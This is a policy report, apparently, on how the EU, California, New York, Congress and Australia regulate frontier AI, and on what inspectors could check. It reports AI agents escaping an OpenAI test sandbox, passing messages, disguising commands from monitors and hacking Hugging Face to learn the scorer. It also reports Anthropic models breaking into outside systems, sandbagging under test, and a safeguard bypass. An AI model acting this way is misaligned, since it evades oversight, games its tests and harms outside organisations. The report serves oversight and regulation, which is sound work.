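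Under the EU's AI Act, providers of all general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the European Commission, evaluate their models, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

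These duties began in August 2025, but for the first year the Commission's AI Office could only talk to providers informally. It gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The powers form a ladder much like the NRC's:

- Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information. This resembles the NRC's power to require sworn answers, except that the threat behind it is a fine for misleading answers instead of an oath.
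- Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can use this power if the documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. A regulation in force since 10 August 2026 covers the technical means by which a provider must give access, according to the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.
- Under Article 93, it can request that a provider comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers commitments of its own, the Commission can make them binding, much as an operator can consent to an NRC order.

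A provider that fails to comply can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The Commission doesn't approve models before release, so a developer can put a model on the market and use it until the Commission finds a reason to act. This makes the speed of the first two steps important.

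### How a voluntary code shows compliance

The Act's duties are short and general. Article 55, for example, requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" but doesn't specify how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, provides the detail. Independent experts selected by the AI Office drafted it, and about a thousand companies, academics and campaigners took part in the consultations. Developers had a good deal of influence over the Code but didn't write it themselves, unlike the Nuclear Energy Institute, which wrote its own guide to the NRC's Fukushima order.

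Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice is voluntary, but the duties it covers are binding under the AI Act. The European Commission promised signatories "streamlined compliance" in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). A provider that doesn't sign has to show that it meets the same duties in another way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Meta refused in 2025 and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the Act still applies to both.

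The code also brings developers' own safety frameworks into the legal system. Signatories with the most capable models must write a framework, give it to the AI Office and follow it. They must also submit a report on each such model explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. But each developer defines the level of risk it will accept, subject to the AI Office's scrutiny. As with PHMSA's rule for gas storage wells, the code's effectiveness then depends on how well the regulator can challenge that judgement.

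The code is more specific about reporting incidents. A signatory must send a first report within two days of learning that its model may have caused a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office first requested information under Article 91 within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests in an interview published on 26 August. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies.

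In the requests about safety, the Commission asked how developers kept people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored a model after release, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". If a company ignores one, the Commission can send a second request, and the company then risks a fine.

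The requests followed attacks on outside organisations by OpenAI and Anthropic models. In mid-July, about 700 agents built on two OpenAI models left OpenAI's closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Its testing partner, Irregular, had misconfigured the environment and left the models connected to the internet, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. The models used simple methods, such as guessing weak passwords.

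The Commission asked both companies about these incidents in October and sent further questions on 6 November. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Developers can report only what they have noticed, and the Commission depends on them for information much as the NRC depended on the operator of Davis-Besse.

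The companies replied on 24 November. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not yet ordered either company to change or withdraw anything.

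The main legal question is whether the Act covers the incidents. Lawyers disagree, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and both companies were running tests. But Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from the "development" of a model with systemic risk, as well as from its sale and use. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

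The Commission's reading seems better, at least for companies that already sell such models. If the exemption covered everything a developer did before release, the word "development" in Article 55 would have almost no effect. The exemption is a stronger defence when the developer never intends to sell the model. That could become a serious gap, because a developer can use an unreleased model extensively inside the company.

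### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, so the state can now enforce what was a voluntary document. The framework must cover the subjects listed in the statute, such as the thresholds for dangerous abilities, the use of outside evaluators and the security of the model. The developer must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

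However, California lets each developer decide what to promise. A company that commits to outside testing before every release can be penalised for skipping a test, so a company can reduce its risk of penalties by promising less. The main protection against weak promises is publication, which lets journalists, customers and rival companies compare the frameworks. A developer that weakens its framework must publish the change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

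Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers theft of a model or loss of control over one if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

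The break-in at Hugging Face may not fit any of these. Nobody was hurt, no known loss came near $1 billion, and it is arguable whether the agents deceived OpenAI in the required sense. Under the EU's code, the same event would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach, with a first report due in five days. A narrow definition spares the state many trivial reports, but it also excludes near misses, which can alert a regulator to a danger before it causes serious harm. California nevertheless sued OpenAI on 16 November over the break-in, alleging inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times.

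Only California's attorney general can enforce SB 53, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, that is 0.2 percent of revenue, compared with the EU's maximum of 3 percent. The statute gives no official the power to stop a model.

Other states have followed California. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar in most respects, but developers will have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and repeated violations can cost up to $3 million. New York is also creating an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. That office could matter more than the shorter deadline, because frontier AI will be the main job of some officials.

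The table compares the arrangements that have applied during 2026.

| Arrangement | Legal force | Who writes the method | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | None on their own | The developer | The developer |
| CAISI testing agreements | Voluntary | CAISI, for its own tests | The developer |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary | Federal officials, in an unpublished framework | The developer, though officials can ask it to wait |
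| White House accord | Voluntary | The companies and their auditors | The developer |
| EU AI Act | Binding | Independent experts wrote the code; each developer writes its own framework | The Commission, after release |
| SB 53 | Binding | The developer, on subjects the statute lists | The developer |
| Export-control directive | Binding from 12 to 30 June | No published method | The Commerce Department, for foreign access |

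### Proposals in Congress and Australia

Two bills in Congress would give the US government explicit power to block dangerous models. Both would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and leave stronger state laws in place, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Neither had become law by 4 December.

The bills differ in when the government would rule on a model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, as the NRC does for reactors. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The regulator could still block a model, but until then developers would keep more control over their safety methods. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside the companies.

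Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Outside evaluators would test models without needing a licence. The government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web. This would give developers the fair process that Anthropic said was missing in June. It would also set a high standard of proof, and NRC staff probably could not have met it at Davis-Besse before the plant shut down.

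Anthropic's draft would override some state laws too. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

Australia has decided to replace voluntary guidance with binding standards but has not settled what they will require. On 15 July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory national standards for AI, which also cover subjects such as copyright, energy and the workforce. A new Office of AI in his department will coordinate their design "in consultation with industry and trading partners", according to Corrs' *Five decisions that will define Australia’s AI future*. In its *Australian AI Update*, White & Case expected legislation early in 2027. The standards will not be binding until parliament passes that legislation. A dispute over copyright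 or data centres could delay the safety duties in the same package.

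## What would an inspector of a frontier AI developer examine?

An NRC inspector visits a reactor and a PHMSA inspector visits a gas field, but a frontier model has no fixed location to visit. It consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that a developer sets by training it, which a company can copy to machines in many data centres. A regulator would first have to decide where to send its inspectors, and then what they could demand to see.

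### What counts as a site?

An inspector could examine the developer's offices and internal systems, a data centre, the cloud service that runs the model for outside users, or a customer that has built the model into its own product. The inspector would be able to see different hazards at each.

| Place | Hazards an inspector could see | What the inspector would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's offices and internal systems | Dangerous abilities found in tests, unreleased models with too much freedom, rushed decisions to release | How each customer has set the model up |
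| Data centre | Poor physical security, undeclared training runs | What the model is doing and for whom |
| Cloud service | Attempts at misuse, safeguards that fail in practice | Models that the developer uses only internally |
| Customer | A model with too many permissions or too little human supervision | How the developer trained and tested the model |

The break-ins of July 2026 are a good reason for an inspector to start with the developer. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face ran partly on an unreleased prototype, and that OpenAI had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards for the test. An inspector who examined only released products would have missed both the prototype and the missing safeguards. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI took responsibility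 five days later.

Inspections also have to cover contractors. An inspector with authority over only Anthropic's own network might never have looked at the test environment that its outside partner had left connected to the internet.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also favour examining the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes safety decisions. They warn that a sound test of one component can give a false impression of the rest. They exclude companies that only use other firms' models, because fixing a problem at the developer improves every product built on its model. But they accept that high-risk uses need further checks where they happen.

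Much of this changes when a developer lets anyone download the weights. Users can then run the model on their own machines and remove its safeguards, so an inspector has no central service to check for misuse. But any expert can test the model without the developer's permission. Brundage and colleagues confine their proposals to models whose weights stay private, since only some of the proposals would suit downloadable models. Inspecting a downloadable model is most useful before publication, because nobody can recall every copy if a fault is discovered later.

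### Six things to check

Most of what an inspector would want to know about a developer falls under six headings, and each requires a different kind of access.

| Check | Access needed | A question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Full records of the tests, the scoring rules and the exact version tested | How did staff score an answer that was unclear? |
| Safeguards on the released model | Ordinary accounts, plus any less restricted versions for selected customers | Do the safeguards that passed the test still work? |
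| Internal use of unreleased models | Usage records, lists of permissions, interviews with staff | What can the model do without a person's approval? |
| Security of the weights | Access logs and permission to attempt a break-in | Who could copy the weights, and would anyone notice? |
| Incidents | The original logs as well as the company's summary | Did staff see anything that the company failed to report? |
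| The published safety framework | Dated records of tests and decisions | Did each promised step happen before release? |

The scoring rules matter because they can decide the result. OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model to refuse dangerous requests, so when the model refused during a test of dangerous abilities, it might have been unable to help or only unwilling. According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (2026), OpenAI counted refusals as successes, assuming that the model had the ability. That was the cautious choice, and OpenAI disclosed it. A developer that counted refusals as failures could make the model look much less dangerous from the same answers, and an inspector who saw only the final score would not know.

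Internal use is the hardest of the six to see from outside. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* points out that without a duty to disclose, a government can't be confident it knows what abilities a company has created before the company releases them. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that campaigns against the early development of superintelligence.) In August 2026 two members of Congress, George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan, introduced a bill to let federal evaluators ask developers how much of their AI research their models do without human review. But a developer with an awkward answer could decline to take part, since participation would stay voluntary, according to Harrigan's office (reported in MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*).

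Checking whether a company followed its own framework is closest to ordinary inspection, since it mostly means comparing the company's dated commitments with its dated records. Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, as Tam notes in *United States*, a guide to the new state duties.

Records contain only what staff chose to write down, so an inspector also needs to talk to people. The European Commission reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*.

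### Levels of assurance

One auditor may approve a company after reading its report, while another may do so after examining its systems and questioning its staff. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make such differences explicit.

At level 1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Level 2 requires the auditor to have more access to internal information, rely less on the company's claims and assess its risks more broadly. By level 4, the auditor should be able to rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They think levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible and propose research and pilot audits to make them so.

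The distinction between levels of assurance would have been useful at Davis-Besse, where the NRC relied on low-assurance evidence for a decision that required high assurance.

By December 2025, no audit had gone beyond Level 1, and few had reached it. Brundage and colleagues give one early example, in which METR, an independent testing organisation, reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Most evaluators had only the same access as any customer. They usually examined a model once, and companies often changed it afterwards without inviting them back. Contracts were generally confidential, and developers could influence what evaluators covered, when they covered it and what they published.

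Even in these limited tests, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, both found problems that developers fixed before release.

Access may have improved since then, but developers still largely choose their own evaluators. In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists complained in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) that safety claims rested entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they had picked. That overlooks the government testing, but it is a fair criticism of private evaluation. The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), but the deadline does not settle what those auditors will be allowed to see.

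Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting the model and the software around it. They want each finding to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse when those conditions change. Between full audits, automated checks would look for changes in the system's behaviour.

### Evaluators who stay at the company

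Another way to keep up is to station evaluators at the company permanently, as the NRC does with resident inspectors at reactors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed on 30 November 2026 that legislation provide for independent evaluators with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

Anthropic had already promised to admit outside evaluators voluntarily. Martino Lena notes that it made this promise only a few days after withholding its Mythos 5.1 model from the UK AI Security Institute before release. Anthropic may have had good reasons for both decisions, but under a voluntary arrangement a developer can change an evaluator's access from one week to the next.

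The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before release or internal use. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the bill on 19 November and had released a discussion draft by early December. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

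CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities and require people to supervise AI research. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated research. An evaluator enforcing such a limit would have to monitor the company's daily work, which is a much larger job than testing a finished model.

Testing before internal use would close the gap that MIRI describes. But it might not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agent escaped during a test. Government evaluators would also run dangerous tests, so someone would need to check their containment.

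The other drawback is that most of the Act would not take effect until 18 months after it became law, though the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once. If Congress passed it in January 2027, evaluators might not begin this work until July 2028.

Hungary has proposed something similar for the European Union, a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts. The team would step in while a developer was still building and testing a model, assess the risks, and slow or stop development if necessary, according to 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026). The Commission can already evaluate models and restrict their sale, but FAST could intervene much earlier. Its members would need advance vetting and security clearance, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. Developers would have to admit them, according to Newsbomb's *Politico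 για Anthropic*.

Hungary set out the plan in an informal discussion paper in October, and its technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, was still promoting it to other ministers on 1 December. The plan faces a practical obstacle because few frontier developers are European. Most of the teams would have to work in the United States or China, where EU officials have no right of entry. The EU could require developers to admit inspectors as a condition of selling in Europe. A developer might then accept the inspectors, or keep its newest models out of the European market and go on using them at home.

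### Government staff or private evaluators?

The two rival bills in Congress, MONITOR and FRONTIER, would rely on independent verification organisations for testing. Representative Lori Trahan, who sponsors FRONTIER, argued earlier in the year that the federal government could not verify every model and should not try. She wanted it to accredit private organisations that would work inside the developers and call in officials when a company fell short. Her remarks appear in thezvi's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*.

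Brundage and colleagues also prefer private auditors under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep specialists, and that giving one institution all the oversight would concentrate too much power. Several of them work for organisations that test models, so they have a stake in who does the auditing.

The small number of companies, however, is a good argument for government inspectors. PHMSA had to find inspectors for about 400 gas storage sites, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts only about five frontier developers. It suggests that government assessment at that scale could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. Even a team of 20 at each developer would total only 100 people, though it would be hard to find 100 who understand the models well enough and will work for a government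 salary.

The institute also assessed a proposed framework that would require CAISI to evaluate each model before release but let the developer go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. It says that if CAISI had too few evaluators to meet its deadlines, developers could release models without the required evaluation.

### Pay, expertise and capture

The EU unit that oversees the most advanced models had 37 officials when it gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, according to the Croatian news site tportal. The Associated Press reported 38 new staff. A staff of that size could be enough to follow a handful of leading developers closely if the officials have the right skills.

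Recruiting them has been difficult. The unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, while it was preparing the Code of Practice. Its current head, Matthieu Delescluse, is a long-serving official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience in AI safety. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a policy organisation, said the Commission needed to offer competitive pay and secure contracts. Private companies can outbid it for most good researchers. In the United States, nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector (Hatheway 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*).

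Regulators therefore recruit from the companies they oversee. The EU unit's head of AI safety, Simon Möller, used to work for Google. Another expert, Wout Schellaert, tested models for OpenAI as a contractor before joining the Commission in early 2025. He has already left. Such people know where to look, and a unit without them would be easier to mislead. The danger is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. An inspector who hopes for a job at a developer may hesitate to annoy it.

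People move in the other direction too. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Ziosi and a dozen other writers advise California on how to check what developers report under SB 53. One of the writers has since joined Anthropic, one of the paper's advisers has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works for the state office that receives the incident reports. These moves show how few people do this work, though they don't suggest that the advice was biased. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period before anyone moves between a developer and an auditor. In such a small field, a long wait could leave developers and auditors short of staff.

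Payment creates another conflict of interest. Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. That rules out an obvious bribe, but an evaluator could still fear losing next year's contract over a bad result. In Gujarat, the experiment removed that fear by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central fund. A regulator could do the same with AI auditors, although random assignment would help little until there are enough qualified firms to choose from.

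Evaluators may need more than independence from the companies to be trusted. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on AI risk. These critics suspect evaluators of exaggerating the danger, while others suspect them of playing it down to keep their access. If evaluators published their methods and evidence where security allows, both groups could check the work.

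### What testing cannot settle

Even an inspector with the right skills, complete access and no conflict of interest would have no agreed test for declaring a model safe. Getting a model to do something dangerous proves that it can, but a failed attempt may mean either that the model is harmless or that the tester asked in the wrong way. Brundage and colleagues note that the results of adversarial testing, in which experts try to make a model misbehave, depend on the experts' skill. Standard sets of test questions have other weaknesses. For example, a model may have seen the questions in training, and a high score may not measure the ability that the test's name suggests.

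Models may also behave differently when someone is testing them. Brundage and colleagues expect more capable systems to be more likely to perform badly on purpose, which would hide a dangerous ability. The NRC never had to allow for this, because steel behaves the same whether or not it is being inspected.

An inspector can look for such behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, but can't count on finding it there. OpenAI reported, as Martino Lena notes, that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor reliably. OpenAI released the model anyway, treating the model's underlying good behaviour as the main safeguard, and said it would not accept any further loss of monitorability. A model that could control what its reasoning showed might also mislead an inspector who relied on this method.

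Martino Lena argues that even with better science, someone still has to decide what counts as harmful and when testing has gone on long enough. At present, developers mostly make those decisions. She suggests that the EU's AI Office publish a list of these decisions and require every developer to explain its choice on each one. Officials could then compare developers and question any that stopped testing much earlier than the rest. This comparison would be useful even before regulators agree on a standard, but it would not show which developer was right.

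### Checking conduct instead

An inspector can still check what the company did. Anthropic believed that its models' test environment had no connection to the internet before the models broke into three organisations. An inspector could have checked this without knowing anything about how the models reasoned. At OpenAI, an inspector could have asked what would contain the agents once staff had turned the safeguards off. NRC inspectors found the missing cable at LaSalle in much the same way, by comparing a plan with the equipment.

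An inspector can learn from the company's records whether staff ran the tests promised in its framework, whether anyone objected to a release, and who overruled them. The inspector can also compare the incident log with the reports the company sent to regulators. *Trust but Verify* describes a similar approach in SB 53, under which companies design their own safety practices and officials check their claims.

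This approach gives developers a reason to do what they have promised and makes it riskier to hide a problem. It also produces evidence that regulators could use to write a later rule. But a company can keep perfect records and still release a dangerous model if its tests were poor or nobody knew what to test for. Similarly, reactors with cracked nozzles could pass every inspection the ASME code required.

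The public may take a clean inspection report as proof that a model is safe. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where many people think an audit guarantees that a company has committed no fraud, though auditors claim much less. An AI developer with a clean report would have a strong incentive to advertise its model as safe. The regulator could reduce the misunderstanding by requiring each report to list what the inspector checked, what the company refused to show and which hazards nobody knew how to test.

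## Does the path from notice to rule suit the hazards of deploying frontier AI?

An inspector can check whether a developer has kept its promises, but a regulator first has to decide which promises to make compulsory, and when. In older industries, agencies usually decided after watching a hazard for years. That approach works much better for some harms from frontier models than for others.

### Five conditions

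The older cases suggest that a regulator can reasonably start with advice and tighten it later if five conditions hold:

- The hazard repeats in much the same form. The cracks at Oconee, for example, were a warning about other reactors with the same nozzles.
- Somebody knows how to fix it. CFM had published its ultrasonic check for fan blades a year before the FAA made it compulsory.
- The regulator can find every site. The NRC knew where all 69 pressurised water reactors were.
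- People have time to learn. The corrosion at Davis-Besse went on for at least four years before workers found the hole.
- Society can survive the failures that happen while the regulator is learning.

Even when the last condition holds, many people can die. The FAA relied on voluntary bulletins about the DC-10 cargo door, for example, and 346 people died as a result in a crash near Paris. But that accident could not spread beyond one aircraft, and the FAA could still make airlines fix the other DC-10s.

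The table applies the conditions to three hazards of frontier AI.

| Condition | Help with cyberattacks | Help with biological weapons | Agents acting outside their instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard repeats | Yes, often | Rarely, and failed attempts may stay hidden | Yes, at several companies |
| Somebody knows a fix | Partly | Partly | Partly: isolation and monitoring |
| The regulator can find the sites | For hosted models | For hosted models | For developers, but not for everyone who runs agents |
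| People have time to learn | Months, perhaps | Unknown | Months, perhaps |
| Society can survive the failures | Usually | Perhaps not | So far |

Help with cyberattacks comes closest to meeting the conditions. Attacks are frequent, most do limited damage, and software makers can repair the flaws that attackers use. Fixing the model is harder, because attackers and defenders often ask it for the same thing. According to Anthropic's account, reported by TechCentral, Amazon researchers got past a safeguard on Claude Fable 5 by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The model identified vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit them. A developer that blocked all such requests would also turn away programmers trying to make their software safer. The fifth condition could also fail if an attack disabled hospitals or an electricity grid.

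The path from notice to rule is poorly suited to the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. Someone who tries to make a pathogen with a model's help and fails will probably tell nobody, so a regulator may see no small incidents before a large one. If the attempt succeeds, withdrawing the model will not stop the disease. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a set of proposals from June 2026, recommends that governments screen orders for synthetic genes, watch for new outbreaks and stockpile protective equipment. These measures would help regardless of which model an attacker had used.

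AI agents act outside their instructions often enough for researchers to study the problem. The Decoder reported in the summer of 2026 that METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log every incident and independent researchers to investigate the worst ones. Developers know how to isolate and monitor agents, but they can't yet make sure an agent never tries to get around its limits.

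### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began with a test called ExploitGym. OpenAI gave each agent a piece of software to break into and a hidden string of text to retrieve. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but they could install software through a shared service called Artifactory. They found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet through that service.

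*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have attacked it mainly to learn how OpenAI's automatic scorer worked. Most of the agents that went looking for ways to cheat had been given impossible tasks.

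The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). None of this improved their scores. They had worked out the hidden text days earlier but wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had found it.

OpenAI had several chances to intervene. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message to 12 May, during a training run. An internal team noticed both the messages and forbidden internet access in late May. Axios reported that staff traced a security tool's 27 June alert to the message board but decided not to stop the test. On 4 July heavy use by the agents crashed Artifactory. The leaders who handled that incident did not know about the message board. OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted the tests, and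 by 8 July the agents had a new board.

After the attack, a regulator could have used a notice to spread the technical lessons. The most useful advice would have been to check whether a shared service lets agents exchange messages or reach the internet, and to let agents give up on impossible tasks. OpenAI published much of this itself, but its full report came out on 26 August, five weeks after it admitted responsibility.

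The regulator could also have used a notice that required a reply, like an NRC bulletin, to ask every developer whether its agents had escaped from tests. OpenAI has since told California's attorney general that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Meta, like Anthropic, has disclosed that its models hacked real systems during tests.

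OpenAI locked away the model that had led the attack, paused some training and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It took these steps voluntarily and could end them at any time. An order like the one the NRC drafted for Davis-Besse could have taken the decision to restart away from the company, keeping the model out of use until officials accepted the new safeguards.

An order could also have given investigators full access. OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues work on its premises for six days and shared over a thousand transcripts with them. But it set the dates they could examine, excluded the agents' later takeover of some of OpenAI's own systems, and could remove non-public information from their report. They said that, apart from cuts they marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admitted that some of their editing decisions reflected a wish not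 to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. Investigators with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about that.

Only a duty already in force could have worked in time, because a notice or an order could not have stopped the attack once it was under way. The agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers three days after they set up the new board, and OpenAI did not connect them with the attack until 20 July.

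OpenAI's findings suggest what that duty might be. The company used software to read the written reasoning of many of its agents and flag dangerous plans, but it had not run this monitor on the ExploitGym tests. It found that the monitor's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI had improved its monitoring after studying this attack. In about 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents disguised some of the commands they ran, which could mislead a monitor that checked only their actions.

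OpenAI has since adopted procedures that a regulator could turn into a rule. It requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A rule for all developers would need to use a public measure of capability, instead of a comparison with OpenAI's own model, to determine which models it covers. Inspectors would also need to check that staff pause the activity, since the staff who saw the alert in June let the test continue.

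Without such a rule, California is relying on general laws about unfair business practices and public nuisance. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit seemed to single the company out over a problem found at every major AI lab. That reply does little to defend OpenAI's precautions, but it is a good argument for a rule that covers every developer.

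### How much models change while officials write a rule

PHMSA's first gas storage rule took effect 15 months after the leak at Aliso Canyon began. The wells changed very little in that time, but frontier models would have changed a great deal. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the length of task models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. They measure length by the time a skilled person would need, and look for the length at which a model succeeds half the time. At that pace:

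15 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 4.17 doublings

2^4.17 ≈ 18

Public models can now manage tasks of up to 27 hours. An eighteenfold increase would bring that to 486 hours, or about 12 working weeks.

This is a good reason not to build a rule around what today's models can do. A test that is hard enough when officials draft it may be far too easy by the time it becomes binding. A regulator would have to go from first draft to binding duty in less than four months to keep the change within a single doubling. TSA did that after the Colonial Pipeline attack, but OSHA has taken nearly eight years on average.

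The calculation does not show that models would become 18 times more dangerous. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and a model that can complete longer ones is not necessarily better at helping someone grow a virus, for example. Multiplying task length by the same factor also does not always add the same amount of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

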